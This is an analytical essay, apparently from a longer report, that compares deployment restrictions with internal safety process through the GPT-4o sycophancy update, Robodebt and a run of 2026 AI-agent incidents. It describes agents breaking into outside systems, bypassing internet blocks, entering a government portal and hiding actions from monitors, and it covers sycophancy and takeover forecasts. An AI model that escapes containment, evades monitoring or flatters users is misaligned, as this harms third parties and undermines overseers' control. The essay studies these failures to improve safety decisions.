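Postponing the launch would almost certainly have prevented the harm from this version. It is less clear whether OpenAI should have known to postpone it, because vague doubts may be common. OpenAI has not published the real figures, but suppose that one update in five has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that made them uneasy would then have a 40% chance of being faulty, so most of the updates that worried them would be sound.

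Even so, a 40% chance would justify a short delay if waiting did little harm. Users already had a working version of GPT-4o, so they would have lost little by waiting another week while testers tried to identify what bothered them. OpenAI could also have offered the update to volunteers first and asked them about more than whether they liked it. It has since said it may add a volunteer stage before some launches.

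Better process could also have prevented the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not included their work in the launch process. A test for sycophancy would have measured what worried the testers, so that OpenAI could weigh it against the good results elsewhere. The company promised to add one, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even without a precise measurement. The test protects against a repeat of this fault, and the new launch rule might also help with faults nobody has thought to test for.

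OpenAI limited the damage by withdrawing the new version. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days. OpenAI could switch back because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm done in those five days, so it is impossible to say how much a delay would have been worth.

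More testing time would not necessarily have helped with the 2025 GPT-4o update. According to press reports from 2024, OpenAI had squeezed the original model's safety testing into about a week to meet its launch date. That is worrying, but the fault in the 2025 update came from what the tests measured, so OpenAI could have run the same tests for a month and got the same reassuring results.

### A use that was itself the fault

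The GPT-4o update was a faulty version of a useful product, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful even when its software worked as intended. Robodebt used a simple automated calculation rather than machine learning, but it raises the same choice between improving a system and not using it.

From 2015, the Department of Human Services used the scheme to look for welfare overpayments. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads the yearly income in a person's tax records evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no work, so the department could demand the benefits back.

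Mortgage Business reports that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. A royal commission, a public inquiry set up by the government, reported in July 2023. In *Final Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese, Gallagher and colleagues quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

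The inquiry heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, reads its report as finding that the conflict with social security law was known even at the start. The department began with a limited release, but by the weeks before Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Starting small did not protect anyone, because the early complaints did not stop the expansion. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, yet the government continued with it for almost three more years.

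A narrow restriction would have been enough. The department could still have used averaging to choose which records its staff should examine, but not as sufficient proof of a debt. The government adopted essentially this rule in November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging. It is clearer here than in the other three cases that a different deployment decision would have prevented most of the harm, because the harm came directly from treating averages as proof.

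Carefully checking every case could in principle have achieved the same result, but at a much higher cost. If a caseworker needed an hour to compare each notice with the person's payslips, 20,000 notices a week would have required more than 500 full-time staff. The scheme was meant to save money by avoiding this work, so checking cases carefully enough to make it safe would have removed much of the reason for having it.

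One legal review before launch would have been far cheaper, provided that an adverse finding stopped the scheme. Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) aim to make such reviews harder to ignore. A department proposing a new policy would have to state whether the policy needs a change in the law and attach any legal advice on this. The Department of Social Services would have three months to get the final version of any draft legal advice or record why it was left in draft. The commission also asked the government to consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

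The government badly misjudged the financial benefits. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says the scheme was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years. The costs it lists include A$971 million across government agencies and the A$1.2 billion settlement. These costs may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together, but each alone is well over half of the planned savings from the whole package. Neither figure includes the distress of people who received demands for money they didn't owe.

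### The cases side by side

| Case | Where the harm began | What the organisation knew | Deployment decision that might have prevented it | Process that might have prevented it | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Internal tests | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July | Cut the tests off from shared services | Monitor the tests and act on alerts | Fairly sure about access, less so about monitoring |
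| Anthropic's three breaches, 2026 | Tests in a supplier's environment | Nothing, though it held the records | Deny internet access (decided, but not in force) | Check connections before testing | Very sure |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Release to users | Some testers' vague doubts | Delay the launch or begin with volunteers | Test for sycophancy | Sure that a delay would have worked, unsure how much harm it would have averted |
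| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Use on the public | Doubts about legality, then public criticism | Never raise a debt from averages alone | Act on legal advice before launch | Very sure |

In three of the four cases, people inside the organisation had raised a concern before most of the harm occurred. Giving someone the authority and duty to stop would probably have achieved more in those cases than another round of tests. In Anthropic's case, nobody had raised a concern, and a cheap technical check was the best remedy.

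The cases do not show that deployment decisions generally reduce more risk for the money. In hindsight, a restriction could nearly always have prevented the failure, because a system that isn't running can't do any damage. A fair comparison uses the best restriction that managers could have justified at the time, and includes its cost in all the similar cases where nothing would have gone wrong. By that standard, the case for restriction is strong for Robodebt and for the tests that OpenAI restarted on 7 July. It is weaker for the GPT-4o update, where managers had only a vague doubt.

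### Failures and successes that nobody reports

Case reports are a poor basis for estimating how often either kind of spending works, because successes rarely produce one. If reviews stopped 90 of 100 planned launches with serious defects and the other 10 ended in public failures, every report would describe a review that failed. Successful restrictions are just as hard to see. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became news, but when a manager quietly denies a model access to a database, outsiders usually have nothing to study.

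Some failures also go unreported. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI's disclosure. Without that disclosure, the breaches from April might still be unknown. A developer that has never searched its old test records can truthfully say that it knows of no such incidents, so ranking companies by reported incidents would penalise those that searched theirs.

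Most failures that become public are ones that somebody outside could see. Hugging Face detected an intruder, ChatGPT's users could read the flattery, and Robodebt's victims received letters. An update that made a chatbot's medical advice slightly worse could do more total harm than the sycophantic update, but no single user would have much reason to complain.

Warnings also look clearer in hindsight, because investigators search for them after something has gone wrong and seldom examine similar warnings that came to nothing. If OpenAI's on-call staff had handled hundreds of harmless alerts before 27 June, their advice not to stop the test may have been a reasonable guess.

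Who sets the scope of an investigation also matters. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the response on 5 July, so the public account of those decisions comes mainly from OpenAI. The Robodebt inquiry, by contrast, heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and could trace the decisions back to the scheme's origins.

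Developers could make their case reports more useful by also publishing how many serious alerts they received over a fixed period, such as a year, how many led to a stop, and what happened after the others. They could do the same for launches that testers had doubts about. Readers could then judge whether staff had ignored an unusual warning or one of many that looked the same.

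## How a costly failure should and does change the allocation

A costly failure gives an organisation evidence it lacked when it last divided its safety budget. The failure may show that serious defects are more common than managers thought, that they cause larger losses, or that reviews catch fewer of them. Each finding would justify a different change in spending, so an organisation that reacts before working out which one applies can easily spend more on the wrong thing.

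### Which way each lesson moves spending

In the earlier worked example, a system has a 10% chance of a serious defect, which costs 100 in broad use and 20 in restricted use. A review with stopping authority catches 70% of defects. The table shows the net value of three choices after a failure changes one of these estimates.

| What the company now believes | Review, then broad use | Review, then restricted use | Restricted use, no review |
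|---|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs | 9.3 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| The chance of a defect is 18% | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| The chance of a defect is 25% | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Losses are three times as large | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| The review catches only 35% of defects | 6.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

If defects are somewhat more common, the company should rely more on reviews. A company that had seen one defective system in ten and then found another would raise its estimate to two in eleven, or 18%. Review followed by broad use would still be the best choice, but skipping the review would be much worse than before, because unreviewed broad use would lose 3 on average instead of gaining 5. If the estimate were 25%, even the systems that pass review would be risky enough to restrict, so the company should review systems and restrict the ones that pass.

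Larger losses favour restriction, with the review kept in place. Weaker reviews also favour restriction, but the company should then stop paying for the review until somebody improves it. Improving it may be a very good investment, because each extra ten percentage points of detection adds 0.85 to the value of review followed by broad use. Raising the detection rate from 35% back to 70% would make that option worth 2.3 more than restriction alone. But better detection will help little if staff see a warning and let the work continue, as they did after OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026.

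The damage from a failure can also be a poor guide to the losses a company should expect next time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in and the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same tendencies and greater abilities might be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but if it is even roughly right, a failure that does little damage should change spending as much as a costly one.

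### How far one missed defect should move an estimate

Companies rarely know their detection rate, so they have to start from an estimate and revise it. How much they should revise it depends on how much experience lies behind it. If a company's belief in a 70% rate is worth *n* past cases, and its reviews then miss *m* defects in a row, a standard method of Bayesian updating gives:

new estimate = 0.7 × *n* / (*n* + *m*)

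| Misses in a row | Estimate if the 70% rests on ten cases | Estimate if it rests on two cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 64% | 47% |
| 2 | 58% | 35% |
| 3 | 54% | 28% |
| 7 | 41% | 16% |

An estimate based on ten cases falls below 43%, the rate at which restriction alone starts to beat review plus broad use in the example, only after seven misses in a row, while an estimate based on two cases does so after two. A company with fifty cases could see 31 misses in a row before its estimate fell far enough to change the decision, although by then it should have suspected that something about the systems or the reviews had changed.

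A company working with a new technology should therefore change its allocation sooner than one with a long record, because its first estimate was mostly a guess that it has little reason to defend. New models can also make an old record less informative. If a review caught seven of ten faults in chatbots, those ten cases might count as only two when estimating how well it would work on agents that run unsupervised for days.

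The formula holds only if a company sees its misses as reliably as its catches, which is unlikely. Reviewers record every defect they find, but a missed defect becomes known only if it causes visible trouble or somebody looks for it. If only half of all misses surface, a company that records seven catches and three misses has actually missed six defects, so its detection rate is 54%.

OpenAI found hidden misses of this kind after the incident of 20 September. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that agents had reached outside services by a similar route in other cases, and that OpenAI's monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. In some cases, reviewers had assumed that an agent hadn't reached the outside service because it failed to get the information it was seeking, but it had sent requests there. In a separate incident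 on 18 June, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government medical-services portal. OpenAI identified this only on 11 August, 54 days later.

One known failure is therefore a good reason to search old records before deciding how to spend. Finding five similar misses would justify a much larger change than the original incident did, while finding several uncounted catches would justify a smaller one. If the 70% estimate rests on ten cases, for example, adding three catches and one miss brings it to 71%.

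Some failures should change the allocation very little. In the worked example, 3% of reviewed systems still have a defect that the review missed, so a company that followed the best policy could expect about one such failure in every 33 systems. If the first failure came at the thirtieth system, the company would mainly learn that its estimates were about right. Managers might still face heavy pressure to add procedures, which is one way that safety clutter builds up.

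Other companies' failures are evidence too. Amodei thinks every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. That goes a little far as a rule for updating estimates, because developers use different monitors and containment. But a rival's failure should still change a developer's estimate, especially if the developer has little experience of its own. For example, a developer that gave a rival's miss half the weight of one of its own would lower a 70% estimate based on two cases to 56%.

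### How organisations learn and forget

Real organisations don't update by formula. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) considers how organisations can learn when important events are rare. They can examine a single event in great detail from many people's viewpoints, and treat near misses and imagined accidents as additional experience.

OpenAI now simulates accidents by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their security boundaries. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that these exercises found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI could fix flaws in its own systems before a model exploited them during training. But such exercises provide little evidence of how often a model would try to escape without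 being told to.

Near misses are harder to interpret. March and colleagues observed that a pilot avoiding a collision is evidence both that flying is dangerous and that pilots can deal with the danger. The September incident was ambiguous in the same way, because the monitor worked but the containment and the automatic stop did not. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones but still treated it as an important signal, because it was the first since the company had tightened its security.

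Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied the organisations that have launched rockets into orbit since 1957, an industry where failures are hard to overlook. They tested whether past successes or past failures better predicted how later launches went. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned.

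Organizations can fail to learn from a hazard when the mission succeeds anyway. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and hit a booster rocket. Atlantis completed its mission, and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam struck the wing of Columbia, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return and killed its crew of seven. NASA grounded the fleet for more than two years and made large changes only after the loss of Columbia, although it had seen the same hazard on the Atlantis flight.

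The launch results may not carry over fully to AI. Engineers usually know within minutes whether a rocket has reached orbit, while a developer that takes 54 days to notice a failure has less chance to learn from it. The results also don't justify letting failures happen, since an organisation that learns faster from failures still suffers the damage they cause.

Lessons from a failure can also fade over time. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) found that drug companies concentrate on safety after a serious error and then make fewer errors. Over time, their attention moves to other goals, such as innovation, and the errors return until another serious one starts the cycle again.

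If AI developers behave like this, spending in the months after a failure will overstate what they usually spend. Deployment decisions can be easier to reverse quietly than procedures with staff and a budget, but procedures also weaken when people stop taking them seriously. A company could guard against this by deciding, soon after the failure, what evidence it will need before it relaxes each new control.

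*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on case studies of manufacturers and other companies to explain why organisations spend too little on prevention to begin with. When performance falls short, managers can tell people to work harder, which helps at once, or improve the way people work, which takes time away from production and helps only later. Under pressure, managers cut the improvement work first.

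Cutting maintenance and training looks like a success for a while. Suppose a team spends 30 hours a week on output and 10 on maintenance and training. If it moves the 10 hours to output, it immediately produces a third more. If worsening tools and skills then reduce its output by 5% a month, it stays ahead of its old output for five months and falls behind in the sixth. By then its manager may have earned a promotion, and the next manager may think the team needs more pressure.

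In safety work, too, everybody may thank the engineers who contain a break-in over a weekend, while those who removed the vulnerable service a month earlier have no incident to point to. A failure temporarily makes prevention look worthwhile, but it also creates a lot of urgent repair work, which competes with prevention for the same engineers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

From July to November 2026, both companies slowed or stopped some of their work and added internal process. In the table, training pauses count as deployment decisions, as before.

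| When | Company | Change | Kind | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | OpenAI | Paused research workloads that could run code or use tools to reach the internet | Decision | Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic | Halted its cyber evaluations | Decision | Search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Paused Astra work until it met stricter controls | Decision | Tests of Astra's cyber abilities |
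| August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on upcoming models for two weeks and held back its largest run | Decision | Hugging Face and Astra's abilities |
| August | OpenAI | Tightened isolation, reduced staff privileges and extended monitoring | Process | The same |
| September | OpenAI | Stopped one training run, then training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Decision | The incident of 20 September |
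| Late September | OpenAI | Added two independent network blocks and more security testing | Process | The same |
| November | OpenAI | Described its use of safety cases and agreed outside assessments | Process | Earlier incidents and the White House accord |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed the next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Decision | No incident, according to Anthropic |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a trial of a 14-day wait before new models help build successors | Decision | No incident named |

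OpenAI's August pause combined the two kinds of spending. Help Net Security reports that the company held back its largest run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. It restored limited code execution and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. Work on Astra stayed paused until the company had moved each workload to an environment that met the new requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

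Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not proceed until the requirements were met. Like the US rule on high-impact AI, this gives teams a strong reason to finish the work but also a reason to argue that they already comply, so someone with no stake in the workload should check whether they do.

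The September stoppage was broader but shorter. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

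This is roughly how a safety case should work. When one of its assumptions fails, the permission that depended on it should lapse until the company has new evidence. Either of the two network blocks OpenAI added would have prevented the escape. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with live internet access blocked.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes, so outsiders can't yet tell whether they restored the protection OpenAI had assumed.

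The outside assessments agreed in November could provide some of this verification and improve the estimate of OpenAI's detection rate. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will help OpenAI researchers analyse models during training.

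Anthropic's largest change did not follow a new failure. The Associated Press reported (via WPXI) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its latest model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress. Amodei said no specific incident or concern had led to the decision. Mathur adds that the company was using restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own versions.

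Earlier failures did play some part in the delay, however. In his September essay, Amodei said he wanted to slow AI development because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. It seems fair to accept Anthropic's statement that nothing had gone wrong just before the delay, but also to conclude that a rival's failure contributed to the policy behind it.

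METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news or the recent stock market launch may explain the rise.

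The 14-day wait will apply to each new model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. Staff can use it for security, alignment and safety work as soon as the company clears it for internal use. This exemption keeps much of the benefit of internal deployment while delaying the use that Amodei considers most dangerous. But many engineering improvements help with both safety and capability, so Anthropic will need a process for deciding which projects qualify.

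Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while his own company will try 14. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, but a legal requirement would delay every company it covers. If Amodei really considers 60 days worthwhile, the difference between 14 and 60 days is a rough measure of how much caution competition removes.

Repenning and Sterman would expect Anthropic to get little lasting credit for the delay. If the next model causes no serious harm, nobody will know whether the extra six weeks made the difference. The company could make the delay's value easier to judge by publishing the security and alignment targets it had set for January and how far it was from meeting them in November.

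### The argument over trial and error

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn, thinks the company reacts to failures when it should be preventing them. In three and a half years there, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems gradually and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable.

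Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him asking AI companies to make more use of safety expertise from other fields, and not to create significantly more capable systems until new science can ensure that such systems behave safely when nobody is watching. The first request is mostly for a change in internal process, and the second is for a decision to hold back.

Expected harm can grow even as a company learns from its failures, because its models are also becoming more capable. Suppose that with each new generation of models, the company learns enough from failure to halve the chance of another, but the damage a failure can do grows tenfold. Expected harm then rises fivefold per generation. If the damage only doubled, expected harm would stay constant.

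OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The record from July to November partly supports this. The breach at Hugging Face and the September escape came before the largest security changes, which fits Robinson's account. But OpenAI paused work on Astra because of test results, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before the model could harm customers.

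The companies also have a reasonable case for learning through gradual use. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* says the company uses real-world feedback to make its AI safer. For example, OpenAI discovered the faults in its long-running model only when staff used it. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own, while researchers can learn a great deal from current ones about what can go wrong.

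The argument for gradual deployment depends on failures that are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. A chatbot that flatters people for five days meets both conditions reasonably well, because its developer can restore the old version. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems meets them less well, and one that copies itself beyond its developer's control may meet neither. Gradual deployment therefore makes sense for ordinary faults, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

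Robinson's comparison with nuclear power and aviation has a weakness, since those industries also learned from disasters, which killed thousands of people according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. AI companies can copy some of the resulting safeguards, such as redundant protections and planning for human error, without repeating the accidents. But they can't learn from another industry how an advanced model will behave.

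thezvi raises a different doubt about Anthropic. Amodei promises that the company would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how it would reach that conclusion. A promise to stop is worth little if the evidence that would trigger it arrives only with the catastrophe. The company could answer much of this objection by naming, before each training run, the test results that would make it stop.

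### When other people bear the loss

The calculations so far count all harm, whoever suffers it. A company that counts only its own losses will draw weaker conclusions from a failure. If the developer in the worked example bore only a third of the losses, it would value unreviewed broad use at 11.7 and reviewed broad use at 11.3. It would therefore skip the review, even though the review would raise the value from 5 to 9.3 when everyone's losses are counted.

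Suppose a failure reveals that losses are three times as large as the developer thought. The developer's own share of the losses then equals the full loss in the original example, so it starts to pay for the review but keeps the system in broad use. Counting everyone's losses, it should also restrict the system, which would raise the total value from 3.3 to 5.2.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed parties that can't pay in full for the harm they cause. They treat any loss larger than their assets as if it equalled their assets, so they take too little care and engage too much in the risky activity. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses they wouldn't otherwise have to pay.

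In the earlier example of care and activity, the best policy was to spend 1 on care per use and stop at 70 uses, with a total expected harm of 140. An operator that could pay only 20 of the 100 lost in each accident would spend nothing on care and continue to 92 uses, raising the total expected harm to 368. The example assumes the operator could pay 20 after every accident, so it probably understates the problem for a company that one accident would bankrupt.

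A developer with limited assets may pay for a review but choose broad use even when restricted use would be better for everyone together. Suppose a failure shows that a defective system would cause losses of 1,000 in broad use and 200 in restricted use, ten times the original figures, and the developer has assets of 100. If a defective system is deployed, the developer loses everything in either case, so restriction saves it nothing. It would still pay for a review, which lowers the chance of ruin, but it would value review plus broad use at 9.3 and review plus restriction at 4.0. For everyone together, review plus broad use is worth −17.7 and review plus restriction is worth 1.0.

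A company in this position has reason to make a catastrophe less likely, but little reason to limit damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. It will therefore tend to spend on internal process even when restricting deployment would save more. Large AI companies can pay for ordinary failures, but perhaps not for the worst ones they describe. Anthropic's stock market launch in November raised a record $81 billion, well below the hundreds of billions in damage that Amodei fears from a hostile group of agents.

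Outsiders already bear some of the losses. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. A successful suit would make OpenAI pay for more of the harm, but it would come months or years after the spending decisions it was meant to influence.

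Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that labs should shut if their experiments have become unsafe. Tom's Hardware reports that he also pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents, and called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". Amodei supports liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, but thinks regulation is needed too. thezvi agrees that liability alone isn't enough.

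Shavell's analysis gives some support to a rule based on reasonable care (negligence) when a company has limited assets. An operator that could pay 50 of the 100 in the care example would take full care under negligence, because care costs 1 per use and carelessness would cost it about 1.8. Under strict liability, it would spend only about 0.4 on care. But negligence still leaves a careful company free to deploy too widely, and a company with very few assets might ignore either rule.

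A liability rule of the kind Amodei favours would therefore lead companies to spend mainly on internal process. Restrictions would have to come from elsewhere, such as his proposal to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A regulator could impose such a limit before anyone was harmed, and the limit would bind even a company that could not pay for the damage.
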